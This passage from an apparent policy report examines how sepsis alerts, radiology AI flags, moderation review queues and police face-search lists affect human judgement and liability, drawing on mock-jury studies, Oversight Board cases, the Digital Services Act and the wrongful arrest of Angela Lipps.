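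Removing the cards leaves a gap for urgent software in particular. The fourth criterion gives developers who want to stay outside device regulation a reason to explain their products, but it doesn't do this for developers of sepsis alerts, which can't meet the criteria anyway. Once HTI-5 takes effect, what a hospital learns about its sepsis alert will depend largely on whether the FDA enforces its device requirements and on what the hospital's contract requires.

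### Reviewing one patient's score

Suppose a nurse sees a score of 40 beside a patient's name. She could learn from a plain-language description of the model that it uses decision trees, that the hospital trained it on its own adult patients, and that about one flag in five is right. This would help her decide how seriously to take the alerts in general. But the description is the same for every patient, so she can't use it to judge whether this patient's flag is right.

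To question a sepsis score, a clinician needs the facts behind it. If the display showed that a fast heart rate had raised the score, she might remember that the patient had just walked back from the bathroom. If it showed that the latest blood test was missing, she could ask for one. This information is partly provenance (which data the score used) and partly model explanation (how the data affected the score).

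The FDA seems to accept that a general description is not enough. In one of its examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer describes the program's purpose and users, and states that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA still treats the program as a device, partly because the doctor can't see which information the program took from the patient's record or which key variables influenced its recommendation.

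Yet a list of key variables does not allow the kind of review that is possible with the kidney program. The nurse can check that the heart rate is correct, but not whether the model weighted it correctly in combination with dozens of other facts. She can examine the patient and form her own opinion, which is valuable, but she could have done that without the software. The list might not protect her from a wrong score either. In a trial published in JAMA, image-based explanations did not help clinicians resist a biased model.

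This matters for responsibility because the fourth criterion assumes that a clinician can exercise independent judgement. Section 520(o)(1)(E) determines whether software is a device, not who pays for an injury. But a developer whose software meets the criteria can argue that the doctor had everything needed to catch the mistake. If the doctor had only a general description and a few variable names, that argument would make the doctor a moral crumple zone, blamed for a mistake they lacked the information to catch.

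For a sepsis alert, the most useful number would be the share of past patients on this ward with a score near 40 who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours, as measured in the hospital's own silent test. A nurse can read that figure in a second but can't calculate it at the bedside, so someone has to calculate it before the alert goes live and repeat the work as patients and treatments change.

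## Mock juries and the radiologist who disagrees with the AI

A radiologist who overrules an AI flag and turns out to be wrong is in much the same position as the nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues tested whether the flag would make jurors blame the radiologist more.

According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, the team recruited 1,334 American adults aged 18 to 89 whose main language was English. Each read about one of two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities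 for radiologists, study finds* that the team chose cases a real jury might hear.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the story. One version did not mention AI. In two, the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in the other two it had found it. Some participants also learned how often the software made mistakes. Everyone then answered whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, from a radiology news site, gives the share who found against the radiologist in each group:

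| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI detected the bleed that the radiologist missed, the share of mock jurors who found against the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher than when there was no AI. In the cancer case, it was 13.5 points higher. When the AI also missed the abnormality, the radiologist did not clearly benefit, because the differences from the group without AI were small and could easily be due to chance.

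Bernstein thinks people tend to believe AI is magic and gets everything right. Jurors may also have taken the flag as proof that a competent person would have seen the bleed. That would be a mistake if the software relies on patterns too faint for people to see, as in Htin's example of the tumour detector. Or they may have blamed the radiologist for ignoring a warning. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

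### What the two error rates mean

The false discovery rate is the share of flagged items that do not have the problem. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged items that do. Suppose software checks 1,000 head scans for bleeds, flags 100 and clears 900. If 50 of the flagged scans show no bleed, the false discovery rate is 50%. If 9 of the cleared scans show a bleed, the false omission rate is 1%. The first Epic sepsis model had a false discovery rate of 88% in Michigan.

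In the brain bleed case, telling participants the false discovery rate removed the whole penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Telling them the false omission rate reduced blame from 50% to 34% when the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed. The effects were much smaller in the cancer case, at about 6 and 7 percentage points, and with roughly 136 people in each group, chance alone could produce differences of that size. The evidence that disclosure reduces blame therefore comes mainly from the brain bleed case.

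Bernstein and colleagues suggest that seeing any error rate reminds jurors that AI is imperfect and makes them more forgiving of human mistakes. This explains the effect of the 50% figure better than the effect of the 1% figure, which makes the software sound excellent. Participants may have reasoned that any bleed such good software missed must have been hard to see. But a low false omission rate can also mean that bleeds are rare. If 10 scans in 1,000 showed a bleed, software that never flagged anything would also have a false omission rate of 1%.

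A false discovery rate of 50% doesn't clearly excuse the radiologist either. In the example above, 59 of the 1,000 scans show a bleed, or about 6%. A flag raises the chance to 50%, which is a strong reason to look again. A patient's lawyer could make this argument to a real jury. If a product's false discovery rate were 5%, the patient's lawyer would probably cite it, rather than the doctor's. The experiment tested only one value for each rate, so it doesn't show that disclosing the rates always helps the doctor.

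### Reading the scan once or twice

In March 2026 the same group published a follow-up in Nature Health that used the brain bleed story. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the invented patient as a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor ordered a scan to rule out bleeding before giving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a bleed worse. The AI flagged the scan, the radiologist reported no bleed, and the drug caused irreversible damage.

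The researchers randomly divided 282 participants between two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI result and then with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Of the 142 participants given the single-reading version, 106 (about 75%) found against the radiologist, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) given the double-reading version. Allowing for chance, the true difference among people like these could be about 11 to 33 points.

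The 53% is close to the 56.3% in the first experiment's group without AI, so the second reading roughly cancelled the penalty for overruling the flag. However, the two versions differed in both the number of readings and whether the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the flag, and the researchers did not test which difference mattered.

Participants may have thought that a radiologist who looked twice was more careful, or that a bleed missed twice must have been hard to see. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* says the single reading may have looked like passive deference to the AI, but that is an odd description of a radiologist who had rejected the AI's finding.

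### How malpractice law treats AI advice

In an American malpractice case, the patient has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Courts traditionally judged a breach by custom, meaning the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have. Courts in some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done. Both sides usually call medical experts, and the jury decides whom to believe. An AI recommendation is only part of the evidence, so a doctor can be negligent despite following it or can have acted properly in rejecting it.

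Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include AI. If most radiologists consult AI software, a patient could argue that a careful radiologist would have used it, or at least taken its flag seriously.

Legal scholars had worried about doctors who follow AI advice, particularly when it differs from standard treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this concern in March 2020 with about 2,000 American adults and analysed responses from 1,356 of them. In the story, an AI system advised a doctor to give a woman with ovarian cancer either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version.

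Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with a higher score meaning less blame. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans in 2023:

| AI advice | Doctor's decision | 2020 rating | 2023 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
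| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, participants thought it more reasonable to give five times the usual dose on the AI's advice than to reject that advice and give the usual dose. In 2023, participants' ratings of the two choices did not differ significantly. The penalty for rejecting standard advice was also smaller, at 0.7 points compared with 1.9 in 2020. The studies recruited people through different companies, so these differences may not reflect a real change in attitudes.

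The experiments by Tobia and colleagues seem to conflict with Bernstein's first one, because following the AI lowered blame even when its advice was wrong. In Bernstein's, agreeing with an AI that had missed the abnormality did not clearly lower blame unless participants knew the AI's error rate. But Tobia and colleagues had no group without AI, so they could show that accepting advice draws less blame than rejecting it, but not that using AI draws less blame than working without it. Both teams found that doctors were blamed most when they rejected advice that would have helped the patient, at least when the advice was to give standard treatment.

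The penalty might remain even if doctors judged the case instead of lay jurors. German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German hospital doctors. They were more lenient overall, but they too gave their lowest rating, 5.31, to the doctor who rejected standard advice, compared with 6.03 for the doctor who accepted it.

### From online stories to real trials

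Participants in all these experiments answered alone, online, after reading a short story about an invented patient. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together. Deliberation could weaken or strengthen the first impression that the AI must have been right. In the stories, harm had already occurred, so the experiments don't show how often a doctor's choice would lead to harm or a lawsuit. The 73% in the brain bleed case is not an estimate of a radiologist's chance of losing a real trial. The differences between groups are more informative, because the researchers assigned the stories at random.

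There are few court decisions to check the experiments against. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported in November that experts knew of few established precedents on how AI might change malpractice liability in fields such as radiology. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, and the rest can take years. The experiments could still affect settlements, because lawyers negotiate based partly on what they think a jury would do.

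An earlier Alabama case concerned a patient's death and a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, writes that the software developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A contract can also affect who pays, whatever a jury thinks of the doctor.

### The incentive to accept the flag

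Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, on the pressure not to disagree: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist can avoid that risk by accepting every flag and ordering more tests. The patient then goes through the anxiety and discomfort of those tests, and someone has to pay for them.

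Accepting flags will sometimes save a patient. In the example of 1,000 scans, a radiologist who accepted every flag would not dismiss any of the 50 bleeds the software had found, but would also report a possible bleed in 50 patients who had none. If one of those 50 patients was having a stroke caused by a clot, the treating doctor might withhold t-PA that the patient needed. None of the radiology stories involved a patient harmed by a false flag, so we can't tell from them how jurors would judge a radiologist who accepted one.

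Disclosing error rates could create a different incentive. In the brain bleed case, jurors blamed the radiologist least when the AI had also missed the bleed and they knew that its all-clears were rarely wrong. Radiologists who expect a jury to hear that error rate may feel safer accepting an all-clear without a careful search. This could encourage errors of omission like those in the British breast-screening study, where readers found far fewer of the cancers that the software had not marked.

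Reading the scan before seeing the AI result might counter both problems, because the radiologist has to form an independent opinion. Bernstein and colleagues expect this to reduce automation bias, but their juror experiment did not measure accuracy. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says his group's other work found that mistaken AI results can lead radiologists to make errors they would not have made alone. He also acknowledges that a second reading takes more time.

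A hospital could add a second reading mainly for legal protection, and a hurried radiologist could complete it with a click. The second reading would be a real check only if the software withheld its result until the radiologist had recorded a first opinion. The hospital could then log that opinion and how long the second reading took. But hospitals also use AI to move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and a radiologist who sees a scan moved up can guess that the AI flagged it.

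*Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions already keep AI findings permanently on the stored images. A patient's lawyer may therefore be able to find a flag that the radiologist rejected. If the hospital keeps the flag but not the first reading or the software's error rate, the jury will see the evidence most likely to increase blame without the evidence that might put it in context.

Individual radiologists have little control over this. Hospitals buy the software, decide when its results appear and set the time allowed for each scan. Yet Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than software vendors, health systems or regulators. They wrote that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. This is another example of the moral crumple zone, and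 a jury that sees only that the radiologist rejected the AI's flag would probably reinforce that shift.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI tools injure patients despite being used as intended. It also wants companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The association represents doctors, so it has an obvious interest in the first demand, but the second could also help patients. The federal model cards are due to disappear in late December, and without such disclosure a hospital may have to obtain the performance data through its contract.

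Error rates would be most useful before anyone is harmed. In the brain bleed story, jurors who learned that half the flags were right could only reconsider whom to blame. If the radiologist and the treating doctor had known this rate when the flag appeared, they could have asked a second radiologist to look at the scan before giving the t-PA.

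## Ranked review queues for content moderators

Content moderators open only some of the posts that might break a platform's rules, and software largely determines which ones. A radiologist, by contrast, normally gets to every scan eventually, even if software changes the order.

### How Meta fills and orders the queue

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has publicly described its queue several times. In *How We Review Content* (2020), King and Gotimer, then both directors at the company, wrote that software may remove a post automatically if it finds that the post is nearly certain to break a rule. If the violation is less certain, the software puts the post in a queue for a person to review.

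In a description updated in November 2024, Meta lists three main factors for ranking posts in its review queue: how likely a post is to lead to harm, how quickly people are sharing it, and how likely it is to break the rules. Software also settles some user reports, so a person may never look at a reported post. Meta says that when reviewers worked mainly from user reports, they spent too much time on posts that were harmless or only mildly bad.

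Ranking posts by how far they are likely to spread can leave severe posts with small audiences unreviewed. Suppose that software multiplies a severity rating from 1 to 10 by the expected number of views and the chance of a violation. A video of a street fight with a rating of 3, 200,000 expected views and a 60% chance of breaking the rules scores 360,000. A death threat against a local reporter with a rating of 10, 2,000 expected views and a 70% chance scores 14,000. If reviewers only have time for posts that score above 50,000, none of them will see the threat. Meta does not publish its formula, but it says it gives priority to severe content that could cause harm offline, so its system may handle these two posts better.

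In a queue like this, a reviewer can wrongly confirm that a harmless post breaks the rules, or a harmful post can rank too low for anyone to review it. The first mistake can also spread, because Meta trains its software on reviewers' decisions.

### The newspaper post about the Taliban

In January 2022 a large Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported on Facebook that a Taliban spokesman had announced that schools and colleges for girls and women would reopen in March. The post had about 300 views. The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) reconstructs what happened to it. Meta created the Board to review its moderation decisions, and the Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company.

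A Facebook user clicked "report post" but never finished the report. The click still prompted a classifier, a program trained to spot rule violations, to assess the post. It marked the post as a possible violation of Meta's rules on dangerous organisations and sent it for human review. An Urdu-speaking reviewer removed the post the same day for praising the Taliban. Meta stopped the page's administrator from creating public posts for three days, and from using live video and advertising for longer. The administrator appealed the next day, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer confirmed the removal.

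The post then entered another queue, which Meta uses to find and reverse wrongful removals. Software ranks posts in this queue by how sensitive the topic is, how likely the removal was a mistake, how many people the post is expected to reach and who posted it. The newspaper's post never reached the front. Meta attributed this to the post's priority score and to staffing, since fewer than 50 Urdu speakers worked on the queue in mid-2022 and they also had other review work. Meta had already restored the post on 25 February, after the Board selected the case, so the mid-2022 figure may not describe the staffing while the post was waiting.

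Meta's rules allowed people to report on the Taliban, so both reviewers were wrong to categorize the post as praise. Meta told the Oversight Board that it could not explain their mistake. Reviewers had to choose a category but did not have to record their reasons.

The Board found that Meta's internal instructions were a likely cause of the mistake. Meta told reviewers to treat a post as praise if it "makes people think more positively about" a banned group, but did not define what counted as reporting on one. News that the Taliban would let girls go to school could well have that effect. The reviewers may therefore have followed their instructions correctly, in which case the people who wrote the instructions should answer for the mistake.

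Faulty instructions also make a second review less reassuring. If two reviewers each made mistakes on 10% of posts, independently of each other, both would be wrong about the same post only 1% of the time. But two reviewers following the same faulty instructions will usually make the same mistake. Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* mentions further investment in Dynamic Multi Review, a system meant to reduce wrongful removals. Extra reviews should catch more careless errors, but they will do little to correct errors caused by bad guidance.

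The classifier only sent the post to a reviewer, who could read it in full, so an explanation of the classifier's output would probably not have prevented the removal. Managers needed to know how often reviewers wrongly removed news reports under this rule, particularly in Urdu. The Board asked Meta for accuracy rates and for the share of removals it reversed on appeal or second review, but Meta answered only in part.

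### Whether reviewers now record their reasons

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet*, last updated in June 2023, Meta said it was exploring "decision tags". Reviewers would use these to show that they had left a post up because of an exception, such as the one for news reporting. Meta had not previously asked reviewers for such explanations because they took significant extra time and reduced the number of posts people could review.

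Such tags apply only to posts that stay up, so they would not have recorded why two people removed the newspaper's post. A button marked "news reporting" might still have reminded the reviewers that the exception existed. Meta added details about news reporting to its public policy on dangerous organisations later in 2023, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2023*.

In a later case about a Holocaust-denial post on Instagram, the Oversight Board found that reviewers still did not have to document why they left a post up. They could label a violation as hate speech but not specifically as Holocaust denial. In its recommendation, reproduced in Meta's *Holocaust Denial Post*, the Board acknowledged that Meta had started to collect finer details after the Taliban case. But Meta declined to give Holocaust denial its own label, because its classifiers worked better with a single label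 for all harmful stereotypes. It promised to analyse the accuracy of its decisions on Holocaust denial and share the result with the Board.

In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it had launched the first version of a system for measuring how precise its enforcement is and how effective its reviewers are. The system could show how often reviewers are wrong, but not why. None of these statements includes a duty to record reasons, so the gap found in the Taliban case appears to remain.

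Meta's objection about time is reasonable for millions of routine decisions, but weaker for an appeal against a removal that also carries penalties. Meta could ask for one written sentence only in those cases, which would give the Board something to examine without slowing the main queue.

### Harmful posts that stayed up

The Holocaust-denial post was a cartoon meme from September 2020. It had fewer than 500 views, and users reported it six times. Software handled four of the reports, either finding no violation or closing them under rules that Meta had introduced when the pandemic reduced its staff. Human reviewers left the post up twice, in October 2020 and May 2023. By the second review, Meta had explicitly banned Holocaust denial. The person who made the 2023 report appealed, and software closed the appeal too. Meta removed the post only after the Board took the case.

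Meta replied in March 2024 that it no longer used automation to cope with the pandemic shortage. But its software still decided some appeals, and Meta told the users who filed them that they had received a standard decision made by its technology.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes a more dangerous delay. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review either threat promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who passed her complaints to internal teams twice. The first time, Meta removed a different post that used a sexual insult. It identified the threats and permanently disabled the account only after the second time.

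The Board does not say in its summary that a low ranking caused the delay, and there may have been another reason. A log of when each image entered a queue, its score, and when a person first opened it would help to settle this. Most people who receive threats online do not have friends at Meta, and someone without those contacts might have waited much longer.

These cases come from both sides of a trade-off, and Meta has recently moved towards fewer wrongful removals. Its report on late 2025 describes a company-wide shift from automated detection towards user reports. This should protect more posts like the newspaper's, but a threat may go unnoticed until a user reports it, and that report may still have to wait behind others for review.

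### Reviewing the posts the model is unsure about

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Liu and Lin, 2021), a study published by Google, tested different review orders for several models. It measured how well the model and the moderators did together, rather than the model alone, when the moderators could check only a limited number of comments. Across a range of staffing levels, starting with the comments the model was most uncertain about worked better than starting with those that looked most toxic to the model.

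Suppose that software removes every comment with a score above 50%, that its scores are well calibrated, and that reviewers can check 100 of its decisions. About 5 of every 100 comments that score 95% will be wrongly removed, compared with about 45 of every 100 that score 55%. Reviewers can therefore correct more mistakes if they start with the scores closest to 50% rather than the highest ones.

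The example assumes that reviewers correct every mistake they see, which did not happen in the Taliban case. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad, although leaving up a death threat is much worse than removing a rude joke. With either order, reviewers would miss violations that the model classified as harmless with high confidence, so the platform would still have to sample comments classified as harmless.

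Meta's system combines the two orders. Software removes the near-certain violations and leaves the less certain ones to people, but a higher likelihood of violation still moves a post up the queue. This queue order makes sense for posts that stay visible until someone reviews them, because it reduces the time that the likeliest violations are visible. The Google result is a better guide for checking decisions that software has already made, such as automatic removals.

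### Written explanations in the BiasX experiment

An explanation beside each post might help reviewers with difficult cases. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) recruited 454 online workers to act as moderators. Each worker judged the same 30 short English posts: 10 that were easy, 10 that were subtly toxic, and 10 that looked toxic but were harmless. They chose one of four actions for each post, from allowing it to blocking it.

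The researchers randomly divided the workers into four groups. One group saw no explanation, and another saw only the name of the group of people the post targeted. The other two saw a sentence about what the post implied, written either by the language model GPT-3.5 or by two of the researchers. The table shows how often each group chose the right action:

| Explanation shown | All posts | Subtly toxic | Harmless but looks toxic | Easy |
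|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% |
| Targeted group only | 61.7% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% |
| Written by researchers | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% |

The researchers' explanations helped with both kinds of difficult post. GPT-3.5's explanations made no difference overall, partly because only 60% of those for the subtly toxic posts were correct. One post joked that in Alabama, a dating site and a family-history site are the same website. GPT-3.5 called it a harmless joke about two websites, and 40% of the workers who read this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55% of those who saw no explanation. Yet 77% of the workers given GPT-3.5's explanations said they had become more aware of subtle stereotypes as a result, almost the same share as among those given the researchers' explanations. A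 platform that only asked its moderators whether they liked the explanations would therefore learn little about whether the explanations helped them judge posts correctly.

GPT-3.5 is now very old. Zhang and colleagues reported that its successor, GPT-4, explained 80% of the subtly toxic posts correctly, and current models would probably do better. But the researchers already knew the right answers when they wrote their own explanations, so the last row of the table is closer to an upper limit than to what a platform should expect.

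Explanations also slowed moderators down, raising the median decision time from 10.6 seconds to about 15 seconds in all three groups that saw them. Over eight hours of uninterrupted work, that would reduce a moderator's output from about 2,700 posts to about 1,900. If the platform did not hire more people, the other 800 would have to wait or go without human review. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing explanations only for difficult posts, which would reduce the delay.

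The sentences in BiasX described what a post meant but did not explain why a classifier had flagged it or why it was first in the queue. Even a perfect description would therefore not help a moderator notice that worse posts were ranked below it.

### How Reddit moderators use their queue

Reddit relies heavily on volunteers who moderate their own communities and have more freedom than a platform's paid reviewers. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 of these volunteers, who together moderated 408 communities. All but four used Reddit's review queue, which collects posts and comments that users have reported or automatic filters have caught.

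Many moderators treated the queue as a checklist to clear. Others changed the order, for example by starting with reports from people or with whatever seemed most urgent. Some looked for several reports about the same discussion. One advised new moderators to "check for patterns and clumps of alarms, that probably means a bigger fire." A moderator who sees one post at a time in a fixed order has little chance to notice such a pattern.

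Most of the moderators also regularly left the queue to read the surrounding conversation or look up a user's history. Reddit had added some of this information to the queue, but they evidently found it insufficient. In the Taliban case, the equivalent would have been to open the linked article and notice that the page belonged to a newspaper.

Moderators who are free to choose how they use a queue may still review it carelessly. One moderator said that a queue of up to 150 items took less than ten minutes to clear, or about four seconds per item. The survey also relied on moderators' descriptions of their own work. The researchers contacted 1,400 communities, and the people who answered may be unusually interested in how the queue works. The survey shows that people use a queue in different ways, but not which ways lead to better decisions.

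### Scoring moderators and replacing them

How a platform measures its moderators can affect their decisions as much as what it shows them. Suppose that a classifier is right about 90% of posts, and that managers score moderators by how often they agree with it. A moderator who is always right would score 90%, and one who accepted every label without reading the post would score 100%. To avoid rewarding automation bias, managers can instead compare moderators' decisions with those of experts who have not seen the classifier's labels.

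Meta briefly describes its new measure of "reviewer effectiveness" but does not say what standard it compares reviewers' decisions with. An investigator who wants to know whether a moderator was free to disagree with the software should ask for that standard and any speed targets.

Some platforms are also employing fewer people who could disagree with the software. Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Replacing Online Moderators, But It's Bad at the Job* (2025) criticizes this change. King and Gotimer wrote that Meta's reviewers also train its automated systems and measure their quality. AI may well become better than a hurried reviewer at many routine decisions, but a company that cuts these training and measurement jobs too would have fewer ways to find out when its software is wrong. Responsibility would also be simpler in one respect, since there would be no moderator to blame.

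### What the Digital Services Act gives users

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives users a legal right to reasons. Its main provisions on moderation decisions are:

| Article | Who benefits | What the platform must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Someone who reports illegal content | A timely decision, and notice of any automated means used |
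| 17 | Someone whose post or account the platform restricts | The facts and the rule behind the restriction, any use of automated means, and how to challenge it |
| 20 | Either of these people | A free appeal, with a reasoned decision that software alone may not make |
| 15 and 42 | The public | Reports on moderation, including error rates for automated tools and, for the largest platforms, staffing by EU language |
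| 40 | Regulators | On request, an explanation of how the largest platforms' algorithms work |

Article 17 covers demotion, where a platform makes a post less visible, as well as removal. Small companies are exempt from some of these duties.

The Act covers users in the EU, so it would not have protected the newspaper in Hyderabad. If a newspaper in Paris had published the same post in Urdu after the Act came into force, Meta would have had to tell it that the post broke the rule against praising dangerous organisations and that software had flagged it. But the reviewer had recorded only a category, not reasons, so Meta's explanation of the facts might have been very general, which would have made the newspaper's right to reasons less useful.

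The appeal would also have met the requirement for human involvement, because a second person reviewed the post, though that person was wrong too. The rule would have been more useful in the Holocaust-denial case, where software closed the appeal. If an EU user appealed a decision on illegal content today, closing the appeal that way would probably be unlawful.

After a failed appeal, the Paris newspaper could have gone to an independent dispute body certified under Article 21. *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance* (Chu, 2026) compares these bodies with the Oversight Board and finds that both aim to give users more ways to challenge decisions. The dispute bodies cannot impose a binding settlement, whereas Meta has to follow the Board's ruling on a post. But the Board chooses its cases, and Meta restored the newspaper's post only because the Board took its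 case.

### Does the right to reasons reach the ranking?

Rules that require platforms to disclose the "automated means" behind a decision mostly do not cover the priority score. A lawyer could argue that the score is part of those means because it helps determine whether a person sees the post. The platform could answer that the score affects only when someone reviews the post, not what they decide. It could then comply by stating that software had detected the post, without revealing the score or its inputs.

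The argument is even harder to make for a post that nobody reviews. Article 17 applies when a platform imposes a restriction, and leaving a post in a queue is not a restriction. If the threatened journalist were in the EU, she could report the images as illegal and would be entitled to a timely decision, but she would have no right to know where her report stood in the queue. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors that determine the order of posts in users' feeds, but not in moderators' queues.

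The Oversight Board says in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, published with its June 2026 decision, that platforms should tell users whether and how they used AI to review content. Users would benefit more if platforms also told them whether a person had opened the post. A user who learned that software had closed their report before anyone read it could ask for a human review, or go to the police sooner. The priority score would mean little to most users, and publishing the formula could help people hide abusive posts from reviewers.

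Regulators are better placed to examine the ranking, because Article 40 lets them ask how it works and how the company has tested it. They would need more than the published staffing figures, which cover only the EU's official languages and so would not show a shortage of Urdu-speaking staff like the one in the Taliban case. A regulator could ask Meta what share of reports and appeals in each language goes unopened, and have independent reviewers check a random sample of the unopened ones. The results would concern the managers who set the ranking and staffing, because no moderator made a decision on those posts.

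## Police arrests from face-search candidate lists

Police may arrest an innocent person because a face search ranked them near the top of its candidate list. This differs from a moderation queue, where harm can come from a low ranking that leaves a threat unread.

### How a face search produces its list

To search for an unknown person, an operator uploads a picture called a probe image. The software turns the face into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares it with the template of every photo in a database. It then returns the most similar faces with a score for each. The list may contain dozens or even hundreds of faces, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit that the ACLU, a civil liberties group, brought for a wrongly arrested man. At most one of these faces can belong to the right person, and none does if that person's photo is not in the database.

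If the software wrongly matched two different people only once in every million comparisons, a search of 30 million photos would still return about 30 wrong candidates. Florida's system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. The company Clearview AI has billions, and each billion would add about 1,000 wrong candidates at the same rate. This is an extreme case of the base-rate problem, because there is one culprit among millions of other people.

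A larger database also contains closer lookalikes. The innocent face most similar to the culprit's will usually be a closer match in a database of 30 million than in one of 30,000, so a detective who checks the match by eye may find it very convincing. The score doesn't help, because it also measures only resemblance.

Police rarely publish how often their leads turn out to be right. The *State v. Tolbert brief* by NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers, cites a 2020 Vice News article whose headline gives the Detroit police chief's estimate that the face-search software misidentifies people 96% of the time. The figure was not formally measured, and most wrong candidates never lead to an arrest.

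### The arrest of Angela Lipps

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), citing the later lawsuit, reports that an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the picture on the ID through face-search software, which returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps. Lipps lived in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* reports that a Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with her social media accounts and driver's licence photo. Detective Lucas Heck then requested a warrant for her arrest.

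In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), the chief, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives had assumed that West Fargo also searched the surveillance photos. West Fargo had searched only the ID. A forger can put anyone's picture on an ID, so the software could have matched that picture correctly and still identified a woman who had nothing to do with the fraud. The only publicly known link between Lipps and the woman in the bank was that a detective thought they looked alike. Zibolski said his department had taken other steps but would not describe them.

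Zibolski gave most of the following dates in an interview reported in WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | US Marshals arrest Lipps in Tennessee |
| 30 October | Officers book her into the Cass County Jail in Fargo |
| 5 December | Fargo police first learn that she is there |
| About 12 December | Her lawyer tells them he has evidence that she was not involved |
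| 23 December | Prosecutors drop the charges |
| 24 December | The jail releases her |

Lipps spent 163 days in custody. Some of that time was due to alleged probation violations in Tennessee, unrelated to the Fargo case, but she spent 36 days in the Fargo jail before the investigating police knew she was there, because jail staff notified prosecutors instead. She could not pay her $100,000 bond. Ordinary bank records cleared her by showing that she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*.

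The Fargo department at first denied making mistakes. On 24 March 2026 Zibolski admitted several and apologised for their effect on public trust, but he did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. In KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*, West Fargo's police chief, Pete Nielsen, said that his department had offered a possible suspect and that the agency receiving a lead must decide whether it supports charges. His detectives did not have enough evidence to charge anyone over a similar incident in West Fargo.

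This supports Nielsen's argument, since one department treated the lead as insufficient while the other obtained a warrant. But it does not fully excuse West Fargo. If West Fargo's investigator failed to say which image the software had searched, Fargo lacked the fact it most needed, and an explanation of how the software compared the two faces would not have supplied it.

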